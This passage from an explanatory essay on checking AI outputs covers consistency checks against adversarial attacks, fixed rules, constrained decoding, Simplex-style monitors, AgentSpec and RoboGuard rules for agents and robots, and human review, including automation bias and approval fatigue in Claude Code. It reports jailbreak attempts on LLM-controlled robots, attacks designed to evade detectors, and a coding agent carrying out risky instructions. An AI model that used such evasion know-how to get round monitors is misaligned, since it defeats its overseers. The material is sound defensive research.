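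Detection generally improved as the number of objects in the picture rose, though it stayed flat or fell at first. The list of labels stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that related outputs matter more than a long list of labels. But much of the success came from the features of the object's own region, which already carry some information about the surroundings. A version of the check using only those features had an AUC of 81 to 98 per cent.

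A check with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. Li and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 altered stop signs that the model had misread. When they allowed one false alarm per 1,000 clean regions, it caught 54 per cent of the signs. It caught 74 per cent with one false alarm per 100 regions, and 93 per cent with one in ten. A camera that examines many regions every second would need a setting close to the strictest of these. The attacks targeted only the model that labels objects, so the check would probably catch fewer signs if an attacker targeted it too.

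Context can also mislead, because unusual scenes do occur. *ContextShift* (2026) measured how object detectors perform on images with altered backgrounds. The detectors did best with moderately typical backgrounds and worse at both extremes, often failing to propose any object. If a cow is on a motorway, a check based on context might reject the right answer, and the model itself is more likely to miss the cow.

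*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a more recent check, which compares the boxes one model draws around objects with the outlines another model traces. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label, and the check raises an alarm if too few match. The researchers tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving pictures. Every pair had an AUC above 85 per cent, and the best reached 99.9 per cent.

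The best pairs were similar models, although one might expect models with different designs to work better because an attack on one would be less likely to fool the other. An attack on one of the similar models usually fooled both, but they made different mistakes. In one pair, for example, the attacked model reported many more riders and motorcycles that weren't there than its partner did. This illustrates the 1/(K − 1) calculation, since two models can easily both be wrong about a street scene but are unlikely to invent the same objects in the same places.

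Chen and colleagues then built an attack that tried to fool both models and make their mistakes match. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, clean pictures scored 0.91, pictures altered to fool one model scored about 0.1, and pictures altered by the new attack scored 0.52. That was still low enough for the check to reach an AUC of 95 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the speech check also passed its designers' tests, and Chen and colleagues, who designed this check, note that their attack could be improved.

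### Labels that constrain each other

A classifier can also give several labels to one picture. If a model must choose one of the labels "cat", "animal", "motorbike" and "vehicle", there are four possible outputs, all of them plausible, so a check catches no errors. If it can answer yes or no to each label separately, there are 16 possible outputs. Only four of these obey all of the following rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and at least one label must apply. The formula then gives (16 − 4)/(16 − 1), or 80 per cent, for the same four labels.

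These rules come from Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), who tested the idea in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* on three image datasets with 33, 64 and 120 labels. Their check adds up how badly an answer breaks the rules and rejects the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the check would reject about 10 per cent of ordinary pictures, which is a high false alarm rate for most uses.

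The check worked better on average on the two smaller label sets than on the set of 120, so having more possible outputs did not by itself make it more effective. The rules for the 120 labels covered only which narrow label belonged to which broad one, for instance that a particular kind of flower is a flower. A successful attack often changed both labels together, so the wrong answer still satisfied the rules. The 33 animal labels had richer rules about stripes, hooves, wings and eggs. When Melacci and colleagues removed some of these, the system became less accurate against attackers who did not know the rules.

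Attackers who did know the rules could always get past the check by changing the picture enough. On the animal pictures, they needed larger changes to do the same damage if the model had been trained with the rules.

Melacci and colleagues also built a classifier that tells its user only which of seven animals is in the picture. Internally, it predicts other labels too, such as "black stripes" and "hoofed", and the output check uses them. An attack that changes the answer from zebra to penguin may leave those labels unchanged, and the check can then detect the contradiction. Using the hidden labels made the system more accurate under several published attacks, on average about as much as a rival defence that rejects inputs unlike the training data. This happened even though the user sees only a choice from a short list, where an output check is supposed to add little.

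### Sequences and longer codes

A series of outputs can be checked even when each output comes from a short list. A car films a traffic sign for many frames, and the label should stay the same throughout. With 43 possible labels, three frames give 79,507 possible sequences, and only 43 of them repeat a single label. If errors occurred at random in each frame, checking that the labels match would catch nearly all of them. It would also catch the projected sign in Deutsche Telekom's drone example, if that sign vanished after a fraction of a second. A sticker stays on the sign in every frame, so it could produce the same wrong label each time and pass the check.

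Even yes/no answers form patterns. If a spam filter normally blocks 40 per cent of a company's email but one morning blocks 95 per cent, it has probably broken. Checking the daily share of blocked emails would reveal the change, but not which emails the filter had misjudged.

These methods add information, because a new frame or a new email is new evidence. Researchers have also tried to create redundancy artificially by giving each class a long code. With ten classes and codes of 16 binary digits, only ten of the 65,536 possible strings are valid. The network predicts each digit separately, and the system picks the class whose code is closest to the predicted string. If a few digits are wrong, the system can still recover the right class, and it can reject a string that is far from every code.

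Our formula gives this check a detection rate of 99.99 per cent, but that figure assumes that all errors are equally likely, which is misleading here. An attacker would aim for the code of another class, and the check would accept it because all ten codes are plausible. The longer code makes K larger without adding any evidence about the picture, so it helps against an attacker only if pushing many digits in the desired direction is harder than changing one label.

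Verma and Swami proposed a defence of this type in 2019. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reported an improved version that correctly classified up to 17.4 percentage points more of the attacked pictures in a test with ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues then bypassed Verma and Swami's original by attacking the defended system as a whole, but they did not test the improved version. Later work includes *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), in which a model learns the codes.

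### Free text

Free text has the largest output space in common use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 words. Text is still not the easiest output to check, so a large output space does not by itself make checking easy.

Nobody can say exactly which texts are plausible. Suppose the invoice system also writes a short summary of each supplier's correspondence. A test for grammatical English would catch few errors, because language models rarely write ungrammatical text. They are more likely to write, in correct English, that a supplier accepted a discount it had refused. Yet the formula would give a detection rate close to 100 per cent, because the test excludes almost every possible string of words. Many different summaries can also be correct, so a check that compared the text with a single reference summary would reject most of them.

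Checks on text work best on the parts that have an exact standard, such as dates and identifiers, as in Sigloch and Benzmüller's system for damage reports.

### Approving a short list in advance

A short list also lets someone look at every output before the system goes into use, an advantage that the formula leaves out. Suppose a company's customer service program chooses one of 30 prepared replies. The legal department can read all 30 and remove any that promise a refund. The program then cannot promise a refund, but it may still send the wrong reply, and checking the list will not catch that error.

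The company could do the same with payments by having the invoice reader choose from the accounts of 200 known suppliers. This would reduce the number of possible outputs from about 10¹⁸ valid account numbers to 200. The system might still pay the wrong supplier, who would probably return the money, but it could not pay a fraudster whose account is not on the list, whatever instructions the fraudster hid in the PDF. The protection would then depend on how secure the procedure for adding accounts is.

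Approving a list of outputs in advance works only when every output on the list is tolerable even if it is wrong. A hospital can approve the answers "tumour" and "no tumour", but an answer that is harmless for one patient can be dangerous for another.

### How far the fourth premise holds

Limiting the output of a yes/no decision catches no errors when there is nothing to compare the decision to. The same is broadly true of many ordinary classifiers, because their likely mistakes are other labels on the permitted list. This weakness applies only to limits on the output. A person who rereads an invoice works out the answer afresh, so they can correct a yes/no decision as well as any other.

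Deutsche Telekom's premise generally relies on the wrong quantity, the number of possible outputs. A short list of outputs can be checked if the context rules out most of them, as in the motorway example, or if related labels can contradict the output, as in the zebra example. A huge number of possible outputs gives little protection if the likely errors look normal, as with misread amounts and fluent but wrong summaries. The share of a system's likely errors that falls outside the set of plausible outputs would be a better measure.

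The questionnaire does not follow the premise consistently either. Its question about output checks counts for 19.4 per cent of a project's process score, on the grounds that most AI systems have varied outputs. The process score is a third of the actual robustness score, so the question counts for about 6.5 per cent of that. Because the weight is the same for every project, a yes/no classifier with a fixed rule that accepts both answers would earn as many points as an invoice reader that verifies check digits. A project could avoid this by running its check on a sample of the model's past errors and counting how many the check rejects.

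## Fixed rules and limits

Fixed rules take little compute to run, and anyone who can read them can predict their results and test them on past errors. Their main drawback is that somebody has to write them before the error occurs.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule limits a single value. Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, uses AI to take spoken orders at its drive-throughs. In 2025 the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* described a video in which a customer "seemingly crashed the system" by asking for 18,000 cups of water. The model may well have heard the order correctly, but no restaurant should try to fill an order that size. If the software had allowed at most 20 of any item and asked the customer to repeat larger orders, it would have handled a joke and a misheard number equally well. Taco Bell said the system had successfully processed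 two million orders. Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, reports that the company has since extended it to more than 890 restaurants.

A rate-of-change limit compares an output with earlier ones. If a supplier has billed about 1,800 euros a month for two years, the company can hold any invoice that is more than twice the previous one. A heating controller can refuse to raise its target by more than one degree in ten minutes. This stops a sudden jump to 90 degrees, but a fault could still raise the target slowly from 20 to 90 in under 12 hours, so the controller also needs an upper limit.

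Format rules concern the form of an output. A schema lists the fields a record must contain and the type of each. For the invoice reader, it could require a supplier name, a date written as year, month and day, an amount with two decimal places, and an account number of the right length. Accounting software often can't process a record that breaks its schema, so these rules prevent many breakdowns. They catch few misreadings, because a wrong amount usually has the same format as the right one.

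Cross-field rules test whether parts of an output fit together. An invoice might show a net price of 1,546.22 euros, 19 per cent value added tax (VAT) of 293.78 and a total of 1,840.00. If the model misreads the total as 1,480.00, a rule that net price and VAT must add up to the total catches the error, but a ceiling of 50,000 would miss it. The rule needs a small tolerance, because some suppliers round the tax on each item and others only on the total. For three items at 1.03 euros each, the first method gives 0.60 in tax and the second 0.59.

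Developers can also list the actions or values they permit. McDonald's withdrew AI ordering from its drive-throughs in 2024 after several mistakes. In one, the BBC reports, the system put bacon on a customer's ice cream. Developers would be unlikely to think of banning that combination, but a list of permitted ice cream toppings would have excluded it. A permitted list blocks unforeseen errors that a ban would miss, but it also blocks legitimate new cases, such as a topping that the restaurant introduced yesterday.

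Some limits lie outside the software. A boiler can have a thermal switch that cuts the power above a set temperature, whatever the controller outputs. The nearest equivalent for invoice payments is a daily transfer limit at the bank. A fraudster who controls the invoice reader can't raise that limit if changing it requires separate approval.

### When clipping hides an error

An output outside the permitted range can be clipped to the nearest limit instead of rejected. If the correct value lies within the range, clipping always brings the output closer to it. For example, if a room should be at 21 degrees, the permitted range is 5 to 25, and the controller outputs 90, clipping the output to 25 reduces the error from 69 degrees to 4. Rejecting the output might leave the building unheated.

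Clipping also hides errors. If a broken sensor makes the controller output 90 every minute, the room will stay at 25 degrees for weeks, and every later check will find a normal value. Developers can detect such faults by recording each clipped output and raising an alarm when there are many.

Clipping can introduce an error when the correct value lies outside the limits. If payments are clipped to 50,000 euros, a real invoice for 62,000 euros will be underpaid even if the model gave the correct amount.

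### Limiting text while a model writes it

Constrained decoding applies rules before an output is complete. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a grammar, meaning a set of rules for which texts are allowed. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure, which repeats for every token:

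1. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far.
2. The model gives every token a probability.
3. The software sets the probabilities of all forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, or stops if the token marks the end.

Suppose a model that reads invoices is about to write an amount that should start with a 1. It gives "1" a probability of 45 per cent, "7" 5 per cent, "€" 30 per cent and "about" 20 per cent. The grammar allows only digits here, so "€" and "about" are excluded and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to total 100 per cent. This raises "1" to 90 per cent and "7" to 10 per cent.

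Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can't make the correct answer less likely, under certain conditions. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to that answer. The constrained probability is then

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the result is at least P. In the example, Z₁ is 0.5, and if the grammar removes nothing later, the correct answer becomes twice as likely. Part of this gain is only a matter of form, because an answer of "€1840.00" has the right value but counts as wrong if the accounting software can't read it.

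The proof assumes that the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same, and that the grammar allows the correct answer. The second assumption matters more for safety. If a developer writes the 50,000-euro ceiling into the grammar, the model can't write 62,000.00 and will write something else, perhaps 6,200.00. Checking the ceiling afterwards would have stopped this invoice and alerted a clerk, but constrained decoding triggers no alert because every finished output obeys the grammar.

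A rule that restricts only the format of an output can still change a value in it. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" when the grammar forbids commas. After writing "89", the model might add four zeros and produce "890000".

In most measurements, accuracy nevertheless improved slightly. Geng and colleagues tested four programs for constrained decoding with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models. In one set-up, a first model reasoned freely and a second then extracted the answer, with or without constraints.

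| Task | Model that reasons | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% | Geng and colleagues |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% | Geng and colleagues |
| Joining the last letters of four names | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% | Geng and colleagues |
| Joining the last letters of four names | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.7% | 66.1% | Nguyen and colleagues |
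| Joining the last letters of four names | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% | 89.9% | Nguyen and colleagues |

Earlier studies had found that constraining models' output makes them reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the prompts and formats that those studies compared. Some models do worse when they are asked to reason inside a structured record, even if nothing forces them to keep to the format. Letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final answer avoids most of this problem.

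Limits on the answer itself, such as "exactly four letters", produced gains more consistently than format rules did, and the gains reached 17.4 per cent. But these are also the limits that can make the invoice reader exclude a correct answer without raising an alarm. It is probably best to include only limits that can't be wrong in the grammar, such as two decimal places, and to check the ceiling afterwards. The grammar can also allow the answer "unreadable".

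All these models are small by current standards. Stronger models break formats less often, so their Z values are closer to 1 and constraints improve their output less. Constraints can matter more for diffusion language models, which fill in text in several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), one such model's accuracy on a task with structured output fell from 63.9 to 22.3 per cent when the software picked tokens at random instead of taking the most likely ones. With constraints, accuracy stayed close to its earlier level.

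The effect of constrained decoding on speed depends on the software. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary prompting on school arithmetic. The paper also found that carefully optimised prompts gave more answers that were both correct and usable. But in tests by Geng and colleagues, the fastest program, Guidance, cut the time per token from about 16 milliseconds to between 6 and 10. Guidance can insert text that the grammar fully determines, such as field names, without running the model.

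The programs also enforce rules imperfectly. Geng and colleagues ran them on the 45 categories of official tests for JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing formats. XGrammar allowed forbidden outputs in 38 categories. Guidance did so in only one, but it blocked permitted outputs in seven. It is therefore still worth checking the finished record separately.

### Monitors that take over from a controller

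A payment can wait if the invoice reader's output fails a check, but a moving car needs a backup that can take over immediately. Engineers developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust to keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Today the complex controller is often a trained model.

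To switch in time, the monitor asks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if the complex one stayed in charge until the next check. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the monitor permits the model's command only if

gap ≥ d + v² / (2b)

where d is the distance the car will cover before the next check, v is its speed at that moment, and b is the rate at which it can brake.

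Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s², and has a monitor that checks ten times a second. The model issues a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car would have covered 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.80 metres to stop. The monitor therefore permits the command only if the lorry is at least 42.81 metres away.

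If the gap is 43 metres, the model stays in charge. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 40.99 metres, and even holding a steady speed would require 42.82 metres. The monitor switches to the simple controller, which brakes, and the car stops 19 centimetres short of the lorry. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car would need 51 metres to stop and would hit the lorry. Real monitors therefore need margins for poor grip, slow brakes and sensor errors. They also need a rule for when the complex controller may resume, usually with a larger gap, so control doesn't switch back and forth.

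Shielding applies fixed limits to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without protection, the model may try dangerous actions while exploring. A shield is a program that works out in advance which actions are safe in each situation and blocks the others. It can give the model a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

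To build a shield, a program starts with all situations in which no harm has yet occurred. It removes each one where every available action leads to harm or to a situation already removed, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. The shield then permits only actions that lead to the remaining situations.

For example, a cart moves towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 squares per step and can change its speed by at most 1 before each step. With no free squares left and a speed of 2, it hasn't crashed yet, but it will hit the wall even if it slows to 1, so the program removes this situation. With two free squares left and a speed of 2, staying at 2 would lead to the removed situation, so the shield forces the cart to slow down a step earlier than a rule that only forbids hitting the wall would.

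This guarantee is much stronger than the usual evidence of good behavior in tests, but it depends on an accurate description of the cart. If the cart sometimes slips an extra square, the calculation has to include that possibility. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of things that can vary, which makes exact shields impractical for a busy street.

### Rules tested on video, robots and software agents

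*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) tested simple rules on television news, street video, data from self-driving cars, and heart recordings. In street video, one rule raised an alarm when a car vanished and quickly reappeared, and another when three vehicles overlapped heavily. For driving, a rule compared the vehicles found by a camera model with those found by a model using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. For heart recordings, a rule flagged diagnoses that changed and changed back within 30 seconds, because medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the irregular rhythm being tested for. Each rule took no more than 60 lines of code.

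The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen alarms for each rule and found that 88 to 100 per cent pointed to real errors by the model. In street video, the rules also found errors with confidence scores at the 94th percentile, so the model was surer of them than of nearly all its other outputs. A system that refers only its least certain decisions to a person would have missed these errors.

But Kang and colleagues did not measure the detection rate, so the rules may have missed many other errors. Their models also made errors often, which makes a high share of real alarms easier to achieve. The vehicle detector had learned from still photographs and scored only 34.4 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, and the television recordings came from programmes with known problems.

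The same software can also correct outputs. If a model labels a vehicle as a car in nine frames and as a lorry in one, the software changes the "lorry" label to "car". If the vehicle was really a lorry, this would hide a systematic error. But when Kang and colleagues retrained the vehicle detector with the corrections, its score rose to 49.9, so they must have been right fairly often.

More recent work applies rules to agents, which are language models that act through software tools or machines. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent tries to pay an invoice (the trigger), a rule could check whether the account number is new for the supplier (the condition) and, if it is, ask a clerk for approval (the response). A rule can also stop the action, carry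 out a preset action or make the model reconsider. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds on average, while an agent took 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task.

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, such as to copy sensitive files, and the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of these, the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in a category of code that can leak secrets indirectly, for example through its running time.

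For an agent controlling a household robot, the rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks it completed from up to 79 per cent, depending on the hazard, to zero. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid on anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. This rule covered 96 dangerous tasks, including pouring water on a laptop. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

That trade-off is worthwhile if the hazards include fires and electric shocks. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so these figures measure how well rules stop foreseen hazards.

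### Errors nobody foresaw and rules that go out of date

Another video of Taco Bell's system shows how hard it can be to foresee an error. According to the BBC, a man ordered a large Mountain Dew, and the system kept asking what he would like to drink with it. Each question was normal on its own, so a limit on quantities or a list of permitted questions would have allowed it. A developer can block the system from asking the same question three times in a row, but probably only after seeing or imagining this kind of failure.

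Listing what is permitted reduces the need to foresee what could go wrong. For example, a rule that allows pouring only onto listed objects prevents pouring onto a laptop, even if nobody thought of laptops when writing it.

Rules can also become wrong when circumstances change. Germany lowered its standard VAT rate from 19 to 16 per cent for the second half of 2020. A cross-field rule with 19 per cent written into it would have rejected every correct invoice that used the new rate. The company would have noticed the rejections quickly, but a rule that becomes too loose raises no alarm. If a supplier's monthly bill falls from 40,000 euros to 400, a ceiling of 50,000 will still accept every correct invoice, but it will no longer catch a misplaced decimal point that turns 400 into 40,000.

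Tightening a rule can block valid outputs, as with the ceiling on amounts. A car travelling at 72 km/h towards a stationary lorry needs a gap of about 43 metres, but a fixed minimum of 43 metres would make city driving impossible. The formula in the Simplex example avoids this by accounting for speed.

### Translating words into logic

Free text is especially hard to cover with rules because the same meaning can take many forms. A company that doesn't want its customer service program to promise refunds could ban the word "refund". The program could still promise to "send your money back", and the ban would also block the correct sentence "We cannot offer a refund".

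Supporters of logic-based checks reply that software can first translate the text into precise statements and then apply rules to those. Suppose a contract grants a 2 per cent discount only on invoices paid within 14 days, and the invoice system writes, "We will pay on day 20 and deduct the discount." A language model can translate this into the statements that payment is made on day 20 and that the discount applies. A logic program then finds that these contradict the contract, however the original sentence was worded. The logic program always gives the same result for the same statements, but the language model can mistranslate the text, so the check as a whole is no longer purely a fixed rule.

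Researchers have tested this approach most directly on robots. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforced constraints that people had stated in words by using temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more elaborate system called RoboGuard. Its designers gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model reads these rules together with a map of the robot's surroundings and translates them into temporal logic. If the map shows a person in area 3, for example, it might write "never go to area 3". The model doesn't see the user's instructions, so a malicious user has a harder time influencing it.

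A second program checks each step of the robot's plan against the formulas. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the monitor's rules change with the map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore while the map was empty, then added a constraint when a person appeared.

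Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. They used prompts designed to get round the safety training of the model that planned the robot's actions. Without RoboGuard, 92.3 per cent of these attempts succeeded. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3 per cent, or 5.2 per cent when attackers could see its internal workings. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all of the attacks, which had all succeeded without it.

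RoboGuard did not block any of the ten safe tasks in the real-world test. Ten tasks are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a system that wrongly blocks one safe task in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance of blocking none of them.

The researchers proved that the second program never approves a plan that violates the formulas. The remaining failures therefore came from missing or wrong formulas, for instance when the first model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The quality of the translation made a large difference. In one test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when the model had to write the formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7 per cent when the researchers also made its choice of words more random. The map is another source of error, because a constraint about people can't protect someone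 the robot hasn't detected.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model translate safety requirements into AgentSpec rules. These rules stopped 87 per cent of risky code and prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios, while rules written by people prevented it in all eight. For household robots, the paper reports a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, but elsewhere describes the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases stopped. Recall is the usual measure of that share, so it could be as low as 71 per cent.

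Some of the generated rules were too narrow and others too broad. One covered only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. Another turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. A driving rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the human-written rule adjusted the distance for following, giving way and overtaking.

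These experiments translated short safety requirements for machines with a known set of actions. Ordinary prose is probably harder to translate, since a summary of a supplier's letters can make claims about almost anything. An engineer can read a dozen generated rules once and fix the one that bans pouring, but checking the translation of every summary would take about as long as checking the summaries themselves.

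## Human review

Deutsche Telekom trusts human review because it believes that people usually check decisions for plausibility without realising it, so their errors have done much less damage in the past. Its questionnaire rewards projects in which the model only advises a human decision-maker. The question about this counts for 25.8 per cent of the process score, more than any other. If a clerk decides on each payment with the invoice reader's help, the company could earn full points for that clerk both there and on the question about output checks.

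Experiments show that people often fail to check a machine's suggestions in this way, even though they may well check their own decisions like this. The experiments also show that the result depends on what people see, how often they find an error, and how much time they have.

### Three ways to involve a person

A person can make the decision and treat the model's output as advice. For example, a clerk can enter a payment with the invoice open and the model's reading beside it. The clerk can then catch any misreading, even 1,480 for 1,840, by checking it against the invoice. But reading every invoice properly takes about as long as working without the model, so it is tempting to copy the model's reading.

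A person can instead approve or reject each finished output. The errors they can catch depend on what the screen shows. A clerk who sees only the supplier, date, amount and account number may notice that 184,000 euros is a lot for printer paper, but can't tell that 1,480 should have been 1,840. If the screen also shows the scanned invoice, the clerk can compare the two.

A person can instead review only some outputs. If clerks see only the invoices that another check has flagged, they can't catch errors that the check misses. Reviewing a random 2 per cent of invoices will stop at most about 2 per cent of the errors, but the clerks will learn how often the model makes mistakes, and they may find a kind of error that nobody had thought to check for.

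### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, even when other information contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

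| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of the mammogram cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

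These figures probably don't apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. After the first ten suggestions, three in ten were wrong, and a product with that error rate would probably not stay in use. The experiment also compared images with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

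*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include that comparison. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but 23 per cent when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 per cent, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 63 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 readings per group and condition, but both experiments suggest that experience gives people some protection against the AI's mistakes.

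People can defer even when the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others read that an AI had.

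When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 22 per cent after statistical adjustment. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. But even the teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague were off by almost half of the original three-point error. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that reviewers defer to any answer they are shown, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

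### When a person improves on the model

If people follow wrong suggestions and sometimes overrule right ones, a company might do better with the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They compared these using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

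The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
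| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones had little basis for overruling the AI.

Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but this could be due to chance. Human review is the less promising kind of task, because the reviewer chooses between two options, approving or rejecting an output.

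The pattern is the same with newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier analysis, in which nearly all the experiments had the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

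If clerks misread more invoices than the model does, letting them make the final decision on every invoice would probably make the invoice reader less accurate. It could still save money, because a clerk who wrongly changes ten dates might also stop a mistaken payment of 184,000 euros. It would be better still to have clerks check what the model can't, such as whether the goods arrived.

### Approval fatigue

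When a system asks for approval many times a day, people may stop reading what they approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's model Claude writes and runs code on a user's computer. The program originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands.

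A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they read at least some requests. However, they may reject a plan just because they want something else.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

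An automated check, itself a trained model, blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

People may do somewhat better in real work, since the testers were not risking their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But neither point easily explains why the same kind of tester did so much worse after 50 prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

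### Rare errors and missing information

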